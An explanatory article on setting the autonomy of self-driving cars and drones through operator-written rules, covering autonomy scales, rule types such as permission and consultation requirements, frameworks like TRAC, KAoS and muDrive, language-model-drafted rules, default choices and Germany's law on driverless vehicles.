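# Setting the autonomy of vehicles and drones by rules: permissions, complete rule sets and rule conflicts

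## What it means to set a vehicle's autonomy by rules

Norm-based autonomy uses rules to set how much a self-driving vehicle or drone decides for itself. The operator, the person or organisation that supervises the vehicle, writes rules for what it may do, must do and must not do, and when it must consult the operator. The more familiar method is to choose an autonomy level on a numbered scale from full human control to a machine that works alone.

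### Autonomy levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed one of the earliest autonomy scales in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and the arms and sensors they carry. The scale's ten levels range from the human doing the work to the computer deciding and acting alone. Other researchers later applied the levels separately to perception, analysis, decision-making and action, so that one machine could rank high at analysing a scene and low at acting on it. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008) point out in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* that the scale is abstract, taking no account of the mission or the surroundings.

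The usual reference for cars is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). The levels differ in how they divide two jobs between the driver and the system. The first is driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road. The second is the fallback, which is whatever has to happen when the system cannot continue.

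- At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest.
- At Level 2 it does both while the driver supervises.
- At Level 3 it does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request.
- At Level 4 it also handles the fallback, by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as being parked on the shoulder.
- Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive.

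Manufacturers design every automated feature below Level 5 only for certain road types, speeds, weather and other conditions. SAE International calls these conditions the feature's operational design domain.

NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2004), the work of a group of US federal agencies, covers unmanned vehicles in the air, on the ground and in water. It defines autonomy as a vehicle's own ability to sense, plan, decide and act towards goals that a human has assigned. The level depends on how complex the mission is, how difficult the environment is, and how much interaction with humans the vehicle needs. The framework combines detailed metrics for all three into a single figure that goes up to 10. This figure takes account of the mission and the surroundings, but it is hard to interpret. For example, two vehicles could get the same figure, one by doing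 a hard job with frequent help and the other by doing an easy job with none. Mercier and colleagues object that the scheme adds together many unlike metrics, and that somebody still has to judge how much weight each task deserves.

Some designs use adjustable autonomy, which lets a vehicle move between predefined levels of autonomy as circumstances change. Mercier and colleagues see the levels themselves as the main limitation, because designers define them in advance, there can only be so many, and each one divides the tasks between human and machine in a static way. Suppose an operator wants a drone to choose its own route and, on ordinary flights, its own landing place, but to ask where to land when it carries blood for a patient. If no level combines those choices, the nearest one gives the drone either too much freedom or too little.

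The SAE levels are coarse in this way too, although SAE International designed them to describe features, not to control them, and the document that defines them imposes no requirements. One car may offer cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4, and its level at any moment is that of the feature in use. Weather and speed matter only through the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the whole feature may run. The driving task excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel, so a car's level does not determine who chooses which hospital to go to.

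In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) call the SAE scheme today's prevalent taxonomy and collect criticisms of it. One is that its six levels, with so little room for the user to intervene, imply an "all or nothing" view of human control. Another is that people still read the levels as a ranking in which higher is better, although the SAE document treats them as categories. Kim and colleagues also warn that proposing a clearly better taxonomy is far from straightforward.

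### A level that comes from a norm

Rules avoid the need for a better scale, because they attach conditions to a single decision instead of a whole mode of operation. In their survey of the field, Mercier and colleagues describe an approach, credited to Myers and Morley (2001), in which a norm determines the level of autonomy. The operator sets permissions and restrictions on the agent (the vehicle, or the software that acts for it), and its autonomy is whatever those rules leave open. The survey gives this example of a rule: "In case of medical emergency, consult the operator to choose landing location."

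That rule has a condition (a medical emergency), a decision (where to land) and a person to consult. When there is no emergency, the rule does not apply, and the aircraft may choose where to land unless another rule restricts it. During an emergency, it still holds its altitude and avoids obstacles without asking anyone. The aircraft therefore has no single level of autonomy, because its freedom differs from one decision to the next and changes with the circumstances. The operator can widen or narrow that freedom by editing one line.

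Rules do not make a vehicle more capable. A drone that cannot recognise a landing place, for example, cannot use a permission to choose one. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, ties the degree of autonomy to the range of goals an agent can pursue, so a car that can also overtake and cross intersections has far more autonomy than one that can only keep its lane. Norm-based autonomy takes such abilities as given and sets how much of them the operator lets the vehicle use.

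Mercier and colleagues had serious doubts about the approach. The operator has to supply a complete set of rules, which means a great many, and the rules may conflict. The agent also cannot adapt by itself, because a human has settled its behaviour beforehand. These are still the right objections to start from, although they take up only a few lines of a literature review and rest on argument, not on a trial.

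Mercier and colleagues' complaint that rule sets don't adapt is the weakest, because that rigidity also makes them possible to check. A rule set stays the same until somebody edits it, so an engineer can examine before the flight exactly what will apply during it. In the same survey, they reject agents that learn when to call for help as unsuitable for critical systems, because it is hard to validate how a learning agent will behave in an unexpected situation.

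Concerns about the number of rules and the danger of conflict are harder to answer. Both problems get worse in emergencies, when several unusual conditions tend to hold at once. Mercier and colleagues also object that most studies in the field accept the operator's inputs as they are, although operators make mistakes too. An operator who writes a bad rule may not learn of it until the drone follows it days later. Mercier and colleagues preferred to have the vehicle and operator share authority, with software that reassigns tasks when their plans clash.

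### The vocabulary of norms

Recent definitions fit the 2008 description well. Sifakis defines norms as rules that determine which actions an agent may, must or must not take in a particular situation, and gives traffic rules as a typical case. He distinguishes norms from physical constraints, which nothing can violate. A concrete barrier stops a car regardless of what the car's software computes, but a car can drive through a red light, and somebody may then face a penalty. Writing a rule down is therefore not enough, because the vehicle's software also has to make the vehicle follow it.

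*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) distinguishes legal norms, such as traffic law for autonomous vehicles, from social norms, such as queuing, and ethical norms, such as fairness. It also separates regulative norms, which govern conduct, from constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. Nearly all the rules an operator writes are regulative, but they constantly depend on constitutive norms. For example, a rule against landing above people is of little use until someone has decided whether a person under a bus shelter counts.

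Five invented rules for a drone show how the terms work:

- R1: if the battery is low, land on the spot.
- R2: do not land above people.
- R3: if the link is lost, return to base.
- R4: do not enter a restricted zone.
- R5: on an emergency medical flight, ask the operator before choosing a landing place.

How these rules apply to the drone depends on five yes-or-no conditions: whether the battery is low, whether people are below, whether the link is lost, whether every way out crosses a restricted zone, and whether the flight is an emergency medical flight. Each combination of answers is one situation, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 situations.

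| Term | Meaning | On the road | In the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | A rule stating what an agent may, must or must not do in given circumstances | Cars joining a roundabout give way to cars already on it | Any one of R1 to R5 |
| Permission | A rule that allows an action | A car may use the bus lane after 7 p.m. | The drone may land on any empty pad at its base (not among the five) |
| Prohibition | A rule that the vehicle must not take an action when stated conditions hold | Do not cross a solid centre line | R2, R4 |
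| Obligation | A rule that the vehicle must take an action when stated conditions hold | Stop at a red light | R1, R3 |
| Permission requirement | A rule that the vehicle must get approval before a stated kind of action | A driverless taxi needs approval before it reverses out of a blocked street | The drone needs approval before it takes off again after a hard landing (not among the five) |
| Consultation requirement | A rule that the vehicle must pass a stated kind of decision to the operator | A driverless taxi asks which detour to take around a closed road | R5 |
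| Default | What holds when no rule applies | Permissive: a car may use any road that no rule closes to it | Restrictive: the drone may fly only where a rule permits it |
| Gap | A situation in which no rule settles what to do, so that the default decides | A car has a rule for a red signal and a rule for a green one, and the signal is dark | None of the five conditions holds |
| Rule conflict | A situation in which no available action satisfies every rule in force | A car at a red light must clear the way for an ambulance behind it, with no room on either side, and must not cross the stop line | The battery is low and there are people below: R1 requires a landing on the spot and R2 forbids it |

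Permission and consultation requirements both make the vehicle check with the operator before it acts. Under a permission requirement, the vehicle has already chosen an action, and the operator approves or rejects it. Under a consultation requirement, the operator has to look at the options and choose one, which is more work and probably takes longer.

The choice of default matters here because R1 to R5 contain no permissions. Under a permissive default, this does little harm, since on an uneventful flight the drone may do anything except enter a restricted zone. Under a restrictive default, the same five rules would leave the drone with no permitted action in the air, where even hovering is an action and drains the battery. An operator who prefers the restrictive default, which seems more cautious, therefore has to write permissions for ordinary flight as well as rules for when something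 goes wrong. A rule set is complete when it determines, for every situation within the agreed operating conditions, what the vehicle must or may do or whom it must ask.

A default tells the vehicle what to do when no rule applies, but it doesn't help when rules conflict. Conflicts are also easy to overlook. R1 and R2 are both sensible, neither mentions the other, and on most flights the drone can obey both. They conflict only when the battery is low and there are people below. Mercier and colleagues, however, use "conflict" mainly for a clash over resources, as when the operator and the autopilot try to move an aircraft in different directions at once. Their classification includes contradictory rules as a single entry, inconsistencies between procedures.

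Researchers have built formal languages for rules of this kind, including the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language of Gelfond and Lobo. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025) explains that a policy in this language is a collection of authorization and obligation statements. R2 would read `¬permitted(land) if people_below`, where ¬ means "not", and R1 would read `obl(land) if battery_low`. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a softer form, in which an action can be "normally permitted", which leaves room for exceptions. The policy writer can state which of two such rules to prefer. Since "permitted" and "not permitted" are separate statements, a policy may contain neither for a given action, which leaves a gap. The language has no special form for asking the operator, but asking is an action,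 so a programmer could write R5 as an obligation to ask.

### Who makes the rules

The manufacturer usually makes rules for a vehicle before the operator does. According to SAE International, the manufacturer determines a driving feature's requirements, operational design domain and automation level, and defines its proper use. The level describes what the manufacturer intended the feature to do, so road tests cannot establish it. An operator cannot turn a Level 3 feature into a Level 4 feature by writing a rule that the vehicle must handle its own fallback, because the manufacturer did not design it to do so in every case.

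Lawmakers and the regulators who act under them make the rules that bind every vehicle on a road or in a stretch of airspace, and set penalties for breaking them. Mercier and colleagues group the rules of designers and regulators together as "procedures", which both the operator and the agent must follow. They classify an agent's breach of a procedure as a violation whether or not the operator authorised it. An operator's approval therefore satisfies only the operator's own permission requirements.

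The word "operator" covers more than one job. NIST distinguishes a supervisor, who assigns missions and monitors their progress, from an operator, who controls the vehicle remotely or steps in when it has a problem. It notes that one person may fill several roles, or several people may share one. Norm-based autonomy needs someone to write the rules and someone to respond to the vehicle's requests. In a large organisation these will often be different people, so the employee on duty when the drone applies R5 may never have seen that rule.

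The five drone rules could come from all three sources. R1 and R3 are the kind of built-in response a manufacturer might supply. R5 is the operator's own rule, and an operator who deletes it allows the drone to choose where it lands on medical flights. But if an aviation authority drew the restricted zone, deleting R4 would remove the instruction that keeps the drone out, and the zone would still be closed.

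## Writing permissions, prohibitions and duties to ask

An operator usually starts with a wish in ordinary language, such as "check with me before you drop a job". Before software can apply it, somebody has to decide which actions count as dropping a job, which jobs the operator cares about, and what the vehicle does while it waits for an answer. In *Directing Agent Communities*, Myers and Morley (2001) described a framework for doing this, called TRAC (Taskable Reactive Agent Communities). Their work is the source of the approach that Mercier and colleagues later summarised, in which a norm determines the level of autonomy.

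Myers and Morley, of the research institute SRI International, tried out the framework on TIGER, a system that directs simulated trucks and helicopters after a hurricane in Central America. The vehicles survey roads and bridges, find out what supplies each town needs, and break off to help with evacuations and medical emergencies. The operator is one person, whom they call the supervisor. The supervisor cannot manage every vehicle in detail, and so has to direct them partly through rules.

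### The decisions an agent makes

Each vehicle in TIGER has its own controlling agent, and each agent has a library of plans. A plan states what sets it off, such as a new task or a report of an accident, and what must be true before the agent can use it. The agent repeats a cycle of collecting new goals and events, finding the plans that fit them, choosing among those plans and carrying out a few steps. During the cycle it makes three decisions:

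1. whether to respond to a new goal or event
2. which plan to use, if several fit
3. which details to fill in, such as a location or a route

Suppose a truck is surveying a bridge when a report arrives of injured people in the next town. Its agent first decides whether to respond. If it responds, it can abandon the survey, postpone it, or return it to the coordinating agent that hands out tasks. It then decides details such as which road to take. Myers and Morley define autonomy as the extent to which an agent may make these decisions on its own initiative. Under this definition, R5, the drone rule about emergency medical flights, limits autonomy over only one detail, the landing place.

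Permission requirements in TRAC apply to actions. In one of Myers and Morley's examples, an agent must get approval before it abandons a survey task with a priority above 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Consultation requirements apply to decisions, which can be about the choice of a plan, such as how to respond when a survey fails, or about a detail, such as where to set up a staging base. The supervisor can also write strategy preferences, which recommend a way of doing the job, such as contacting aid organisations before sending vehicles to towns on the west coast, or using helicopters only where trucks will be unable to get through for more than a week.

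TRAC has no separate category for prohibitions. The nearest equivalent is guidance labeled "should-not", which agents treat as a preference among the plans that fit, so an agent with no better plan might still use one it should avoid. That is acceptable for a rule that saves helicopter fuel, but not for R2, which keeps a drone from landing on people.

Some of a supervisor's wishes apply to a group of vehicles, such as keeping two helicopters in reserve for evacuations. No helicopter can comply on its own, because whether it may leave depends on what the others are doing. Myers and Morley left rules for the whole group to future work.

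### The form of a rule

A permission requirement in TRAC consists of an agent context, which describes when the rule applies, and an activity, which describes what the agent must ask permission for. The context can refer to what the agent believes about the world, the goal or event it is responding to, and what it is already doing.

The rule's author describes an activity using features and roles. A feature is a tag that distinguishes a plan from other plans for the same job. One route-planning plan might have the tags "optimal" and "slow", and another "heuristic" and "fast". A role is the part that an object plays in a plan, such as the start or destination of a route. Tags let one rule cover a whole class of plans, including plans that engineers add later, if those plans are tagged correctly.

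One of Myers and Morley's examples starts from the English sentence "Seek permission to abandon survey tasks requested by the Ops Manager". In TIGER's notation it has four parts:

| Part | Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent context (goal) | `(ACHIEVE (SURVEY-REQUEST location.1 priority.1 OpsManager))` | The agent is working on a survey that the operations manager requested, whatever its location or priority |
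| Feature | `Abandon` | The plan under consideration would drop a task |
| Role | `Current-Task` | The task in question is the one the agent is doing now |
| Role constraint | `(= (TASK-TYPE Current-Task) SURVEY)` | That task is a survey |

The translation is faithful to the sentence but perhaps not to what the supervisor wanted. TIGER has separate tags for abandoning, postponing and transferring a task, so an agent could postpone the manager's survey, or hand it back to the coordinating agent, without asking anyone. A supervisor who wants the survey finished has to anticipate those cases and add their tags to the rule.

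A consultation requirement has the same kind of context but names a role instead of a class of actions. In another of Myers and Morley's examples, agents must consult the supervisor about the location of staging bases when they are in radio contact. The context contains the belief `IN-RADIO-CONTACT`, and the decision is the role `Staging-Base`. The rule does not apply when an agent is out of contact, so the agent then chooses the location itself.

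### How the agent applies the rules

TIGER enforces permission requirements while the agent is choosing a plan:

1. The agent finds the plans that fit the new goal or event and ranks them.
2. It takes the highest-ranked plan and looks for permission requirements that match both the plan and the agent's current state.
3. If none matches, it carries out the plan. If one does, it asks the supervisor.
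4. If the supervisor approves, it carries out the plan. If the supervisor refuses, it takes the next plan on the list and returns to step 2.
5. The process ends when a plan passes or the list runs out.

Plans that control other plans do this checking, so an engineer can add a permission requirement without rewriting the plans for surveys and rescues. In *Human Directability of Agents* (2001), a second paper on the framework, Myers and Morley describe how a supervisor can also set such policies while the agents are working.

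The loop saves the supervisor effort when the agent's first choice is good, but works less well when the two disagree. Suppose a drone must get approval before landing away from its base, and its operator takes 20 seconds to consider each proposal. If the operator refuses three landing places and approves the fourth, the exchange takes 80 seconds. The operator also has to refuse each place without knowing what the drone will propose next. A consultation requirement would avoid this, because the operator would choose from all the options at once. Myers and Morley define consultation requirements but describe an enforcement procedure only for permission requirements.

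They also do not specify what an agent does when the supervisor has refused every plan. A truck can usually wait by the roadside, but a drone would still be in the air, using its battery.

The design assumes that the agent could do its job alone. Its library must cover everything the task requires, so that the supervisor's rules only adapt its behaviour and never supply missing knowledge. The loop and R5 both depend on this assumption. In the loop, a refusal is useful only if the agent has another plan to try. If the drone can find a landing place by itself, R5 only limits its freedom, and the operator can delete the rule when that limit is no longer worth the trouble. Otherwise, the drone needs the operator's help on every flight and could not land safely without R5.

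Myers and Morley considered letting supervisors define new behaviour as well, but warned that defining it during operation could create incorrect or dangerous capabilities. Their working prototype shows that software can apply such rules, but their paper doesn't show that people write good ones, because it reports no trial with users.

### Policies that block an action

TRAC agents check their own plans against the rules. Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues, in *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS*, a paper from 2003, describe a design that does not rely on the agent's cooperation. KAoS is a set of software services for managing groups of agents, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA and from NASA. Its rules, called policies, are either authorisations, which permit or forbid an action, or obligations, which require an action or waive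 the requirement. That gives four types:

| Type | Effect | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive authorisation | Permits an action | The drone may land on any empty pad at its base |
| Negative authorisation | Forbids an action | R2, R4 |
| Positive obligation | Requires an action | R1, R3 |
| Negative obligation | Waives a requirement | The drone need not return to base if the link drops for less than ten seconds |

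A negative obligation is easy to confuse with a prohibition. Under the one in the table, the drone is still allowed to return to base after a brief loss of the link, but it no longer has to.

KAoS distinguishes what an agent is able to do from what it is permitted to do. Where possible, it enforces policies in advance and on the platform that runs the agent, so that even a faulty or hostile agent cannot carry out a forbidden action. The agent does not have to agree to the policy or even know about it. In *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, Dybalova (2017) instead gives obligations and prohibitions priorities and penalties, which agents consider when deciding whether to comply. She tested this framework in a computer game with mixed teams of people and software. An agent that weighs penalties can break a minor rule to reach an important goal, but an operator would not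 want a drone to weigh the penalty for landing on a crowd against its other goals.

Blocking commands works better for enforcing prohibitions than obligations. Software between a drone's planner and its motors can reject a command to land where there are people. Rejecting commands cannot make the drone return to base, because that requires a routine that flies it there. Blocking the landing command also cannot keep the drone in the air once its battery is empty.

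A KAoS policy specifies the class of actions it controls, its priority, when it was last updated and where the system enforces it. Bradshaw and colleagues print a full example from a military experiment, which they describe as forbidding members of a headquarters group from sending unencrypted messages to anyone outside the group. The printed code specifies the sender and recipient but doesn't mention encryption, so read literally, it forbids members from sending any message to outsiders. This may be only a slip in preparing the example, but it shows how easily a condition can be lost when someone turns an intended rule into code.

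KAoS users do not normally see this code. They fill in forms in a graphical editor, which generates it. They do not have to learn the language, but they depend on the editor's translation, so the editor needs some way to show what a policy would allow and forbid in particular cases.

None of the four types is a duty to ask. An operator could build R5 from two policies, an obligation to request a landing place and a prohibition on landing until the operator has named one. The prohibition is necessary because a drone that only had to ask could send its request and then land anywhere.

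### Limits on single behaviours

The company Soar Technology applied similar ideas to simulated unmanned vehicles in its Intelligent Control Framework, using deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Vehicles start with as much autonomy as possible, and the user or a supervising software agent restricts it where necessary. A restriction can apply to one behaviour, such as firing, without affecting the vehicle's driving or sensing.

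DeKoven and Murphy describe the 2006 version of the framework in *A Framework for Supporting Teamwork between Humans and Autonomous Systems*. It still uses low, medium and high levels of autonomy, but sets one for each combination of task and capability. Their example, with one aircraft and one ground vehicle, has three tasks and five capabilities, and therefore 15 settings. At the moment shown, the ground vehicle's sensors have high autonomy for reporting, and its weapons have low autonomy for attacking.

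Software recalculates these settings in every cycle, using rules about military doctrine, the user's workload, the order of tasks and the state of the equipment. One doctrinal rule requires human approval before firing. DeKoven and Murphy had not yet run a formal user study, but they concluded from building the system that it is dangerous for software to interpret a situation and act on it without confirming its decisions with the user. They thought the user must at least know when a vehicle's autonomy has changed. Their warning is a reason to prefer rules that an operator writes and can read in advance over settings that software works out during the mission.

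### A rule language for road vehicles

muDrive, a more recent language, lets people write rules for a self-driving car. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *μDrive*, designed it for passengers who want some control over how their car drives, though a fleet operator could use it in the same way. They connected it to Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu.

A muDrive rule has a name, a trigger, any number of conditions, one or more actions, and usually an event that ends it. A trigger is something that happens, such as entering a junction, and a condition is something that has to be true at that moment. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *FixDrive*, give an example that slows the car in a junction when there is an obstacle nearby:

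```
trigger    entering_junction            the car reaches a junction
condition  obstacle_distance_leq(20)    an obstacle is within 20 metres
           is_traffic_light(green)      and the light is green
then       cruise_speed(30)             plan to drive at 30 km/h
until      exiting_junction             the car leaves the junction
```

The rule changes a setting in Apollo's planner, which still works out the car's path, using the new value. Some settings act as permissions, such as whether the car may use the adjacent lane or turn right at a red light. Another determines whether the car obeys traffic signs, a setting that Wang and colleagues admit is dangerous in general.

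The ending event needs as much thought as the trigger. One of Wang and colleagues' examples raises the car's maximum speed by 10 km/h on motorways in Madeira, where they say drivers may go faster in good weather. The rule starts when the car enters a motorway and there is no rain, fog or snow, and it ends when the car leaves the motorway. Under the language's formal definition, the car checks the weather only when the rule starts. If rain begins five minutes later, the higher limit stays in force until the car leaves the motorway. A second rule, triggered by rain, could cancel the first. Somebody who only read the rule through could easily miss the mistake, because both the wish and the rule mention good weather.

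None of the actions that Wang and colleagues list makes the car ask a person a question, although a passenger can give the car a command at any time and that command overrides any rule it conflicts with. To write R5 in muDrive, an operator would have to add an action for asking.

Wang and colleagues tested muDrive in simulation on ten scenarios in which Apollo had broken Chinese traffic law, had an accident or failed to reach its destination. Apollo alone passed between 0% and 40% of its 20 runs in each scenario. With muDrive it passed every run. These results show that rules can control the planner, but they are weak evidence of how well a rule set would work in new situations, because the researchers chose their interventions for scenarios they already knew Apollo would fail. Where Apollo could not recognise a condition, such as a congested junction, they used live commands to stand in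 for a driver who could see it.

Other rules had no effect because the vehicle could not carry them out. Wang and colleagues wrote a command to switch on the fog lights, as the law requires, but Apollo ignored it because its simulated car did not support them. muDrive processed rules quickly, reading 20 in about 25 milliseconds. Most actions took effect about a tenth of a second after the command, although changing lanes took about one second. For rule sets of this size, a person's ability to write and check rules is a tighter limit than the computer's ability to process them.

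### Rules that language models write

Researchers have since used large language models to write some of the rules. FixDrive, Sun and colleagues' framework for repairing a car's driving strategy, starts from a record of a drive that went wrong. It finds the moment when the car broke a rule and the near miss just before it, and turns both into pictures and text. OpenAI's GPT-4 then writes a muDrive rule to make the same failure less likely. The process takes up to 15 minutes and costs about $0.08 per violation. This happens between drives, so the model's slowness does not affect the car on the road.

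FixDrive restricts the model's output to a fixed structure, which guarantees that every rule is valid muDrive, but not that the rule is a good one. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a system for enforcing rules on software agents, a language model wrote rules to keep a self-driving car within the law, and they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. One of these rules, however, made the car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres. The rule is easy to understand and apply, but in dense traffic it would stop the car repeatedly, possibly with another car close behind.

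Translating rules into logic can also leave out permissions. *SafeAuto* (2025) uses a language model to convert traffic rules into logical formulas, and instructs it to keep obligations and prohibitions but ignore anything a driver "may" do. This is often harmless under a permissive default, where any action is allowed unless a rule restricts it. But a permission can also be an exception to a prohibition. If cars must stop at a red light under one sentence of the law but may turn right after stopping under another, leaving out the second sentence makes the rule stricter than the law.

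In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the language model Claude generated about 100 rules, which the researchers connected to conditions and actions in the driving simulator CARLA. One rule slows the car substantially in heavy rain, and another slows it when its view of cross traffic is limited. Having a model draft the rules partly addresses Mercier and colleagues' complaint that the operator has to supply a great many of them. But the operator is still responsible for these rules, and checking 100 unfamiliar rules may take longer than writing ten familiar ones.

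Explanations could make proposed rule changes easier to check. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026), language models revise the safety rules of a lane-keeping system within a fixed grammar and explain their changes. The researchers compared eight models and gave lower marks to explanations that were too general to justify the particular edits. An operator could likewise reject any proposed change that lacks a specific reason.

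### What holds when no rule applies

Every rule set needs a default for the cases its author left out. Myers and Morley chose a permissive default because they were interested in agents that work with a high degree of autonomy. Soar Technology's vehicles can also act freely until someone restricts them. In muDrive, a car with no applicable rule defaults to Apollo's ordinary settings, which the planner's designers chose.

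The main advantage of a permissive default is that the operator writes only the exceptions, not a permission for every part of an ordinary flight. A permissive default also lets the vehicle use its abilities in situations that no rule covers. For example, a drone can fly around a crane that blocks its usual route. This flexibility is a strong argument for the default if the vehicle is competent, but not if nobody has tested how it behaves outside familiar conditions.

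Under a restrictive default, mistakes in the rules tend to show up early and harmlessly. If the operator forgets to permit turns, the drone will not turn during its first test flight, and the operator adds the missing rule. Under a permissive default, if the operator forgets to prohibit landing on railways, nobody may notice until a drone lands on one. A software update might also give the drone a new ability, such as landing on moving vehicles. It could start doing so at once under a permissive default, while a restrictive default would prevent it until the operator had decided to permit it.

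But refusing to act is not always safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane because no rule permits it to continue endangers the traffic behind it, and a drone cannot stay in the air indefinitely. A restrictive default must therefore always permit at least one action, normally the one that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The vehicle could instead ask the operator whenever no rule applies, but asking too often takes up the operator's time and may train the operator to approve requests without reading them.

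An operator can set different defaults for different actions. Flying around an obstacle is routine and easy to correct, so a permissive default suits it. Actions such as landing away from base, entering closed airspace and releasing cargo are fewer and can injure people, so it makes sense to forbid them unless a rule permits them or the operator approves. Myers and Morley's reasoning supports this division, since they expect people to delegate routine decisions and keep more control where a mistake could have severe consequences.

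TRAC's notation can express a mixed default in a single line, because a rule can describe a class of plans by the tags they lack as well as the tags they have. If engineers tag every harmless plan as "routine", the operator can require permission for any plan without that tag. The system then asks before carrying out a plan that nobody has tagged.

### The five drone rules written out

TRAC's form suits the example rule set best, because it has a place for the context, the activity and a decision to pass to the operator. The version below replaces TRAC's "should" and "should-not" with "must" and "must not", since R1 to R4 are not preferences. It permits every action by default, because the set contains no permissions.

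```
Default: permissive

R1   Context:   battery_low
     Must:      land
     Place:     current position

R2   Context:   people_below
     Must not:  land
     Place:     current position

R3   Context:   link_lost
     Must:      return to base

R4   Context:   any
     Must not:  enter a restricted zone

R5   Context:   emergency_medical_flight
     Ask for:   landing place
```

Four of the example's five conditions appear here as contexts. The fifth, that every way out crosses a restricted zone, is missing because R4 applies everywhere. That condition determines whether a drone that has to leave an area can do so without breaking R4.

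Each short name still needs an exact meaning. The operator could define `battery_low` as a charge below 20%, which is easy to measure, but the drone might then land in a field 200 metres from its base with plenty of energy to get home. Defining it as less energy than the return flight needs would avoid that, but the drone would have to estimate the wind and the distance correctly. `people_below` refers only to the ground under the drone at this moment, so if the landing place is a kilometre away, the drone has to check again when it arrives and keep checking as it descends.

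R3 also needs an end condition. If the link returns when the drone is halfway home, the rule does not specify whether the drone should continue to base or resume its mission. Someone writing the rule in muDrive would add an `until` line, perhaps one that ends the rule only after the link has been stable for a minute, so that a weak signal does not send the drone back and forth.

Under R5, a drone that loses its link on a medical flight must still ask about its landing place, even though its question cannot reach anyone. Myers and Morley's rule about staging bases applies only when the agent is in radio contact. Adding that condition to R5 would leave the drone free to choose a landing place itself.

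## Fitting the operator's rules inside the law

An operator may usually set stricter rules than the law does, for example by keeping a drone out of airspace it could legally enter, but cannot permit a vehicle to do anything the law does not allow.

Sometimes a vehicle cannot obey every legal rule, or cannot do so safely. If a delivery van blocks a lane beside a solid centre line, a human driver will often check that the road is clear and cross the line to pass the van. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) describe a more urgent case, where a car must drive briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. They add that a certifier may need to know why a vehicle broke a rule. A car may speed because it has stored the wrong limit, which is a fault, or because it has found no other way to avoid an accident, in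 which case it may be working as intended.

Some laws let a person depart from the rules on the spot and explain afterwards. Others allow only exceptions described in advance in a permit, an approved design or a fixed procedure. An operator can copy an exception into a rule set only if its conditions are definite enough for software to check.

### Germany: stop, propose and wait

Sections 1d to 1l of Germany's Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*) cover driverless vehicles (SAE Level 4) that operate in an approved area of public road. In the version that the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes, with amendments to May 2026, such a vehicle must meet the Act's technical requirements, hold an operating permit or type approval, stay inside its approved area and be registered. The November 2023 version accepted only a German operating permit, whereas the current one also accepts type approval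 under European Union rules.

The Act divides the operator's work between the vehicle's keeper and a technical supervisor. The keeper, usually the owner, maintains the vehicle and makes sure that somebody supervises it. The technical supervisor is a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and release it to carry out particular manoeuvres. According to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), the supervisor must be able to receive the vehicle's alerts, but is not a substitute driver and need not watch the vehicle constantly.

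When the van blocks the lane, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The vehicle recognises that it could continue only by breaking traffic law, and puts itself into a minimal risk condition. The Act defines this as standing still in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on.
2. The vehicle proposes one or more manoeuvres to the technical supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal and releases the vehicle, provided that the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety.
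4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

This is a permission requirement written into law. The Act also has something closer to a consultation requirement. If some other problem prevents the vehicle from managing the driving task, it may ask the supervisor to specify a manoeuvre. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre before performing it. If the manoeuvre would endanger road users or bystanders, the vehicle must refuse it and go into a minimal risk condition instead. This protects people from a supervisor's mistake only when the vehicle detects the danger.

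The supervisor has to judge whether the manoeuvre is safe, and the sections on these releases do not list traffic rules that may be set aside. Crossing the solid line could be safe on a clear, straight road and unsafe just before a bend. The Act also requires the supervisor to release a manoeuvre once the conditions for release are met. A company rule that supervisors must never let a car cross a solid line would be stricter than the law, but it would appear to conflict with this duty.

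The Act sets no deadline in seconds for the supervisor's answer. It requires the vehicle to leave enough time when it signals that it needs a release. This requirement matters less for a car already stopped at the kerb than for one approaching its system's limits.

Several other requirements limit what an operator can write:

- **Lost link.** The vehicle must go into a minimal risk condition if its radio link breaks. R3, which sends the example drone back to base, would therefore be unlawful for a driverless van under these sections.
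- **Edge of the approved area.** The vehicle must also seek a minimal risk condition when it reaches the boundary. An operator cannot write a rule allowing it to continue for another street, even if the street is empty.
- **Deactivation.** Both the supervisor and the passengers must be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time. The operator cannot reserve that power for its own staff.
- **Unavoidable harm.** The accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. An operator could not add a rule favouring younger people, for example.

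The stop-and-propose procedure works best for obstacles, where waiting is usually safe. It is less suited to a passenger who has a heart attack. The procedure applies only when the car cannot continue without breaking the law, so it does not cover a wish to go faster when the car can still continue at the speed limit.

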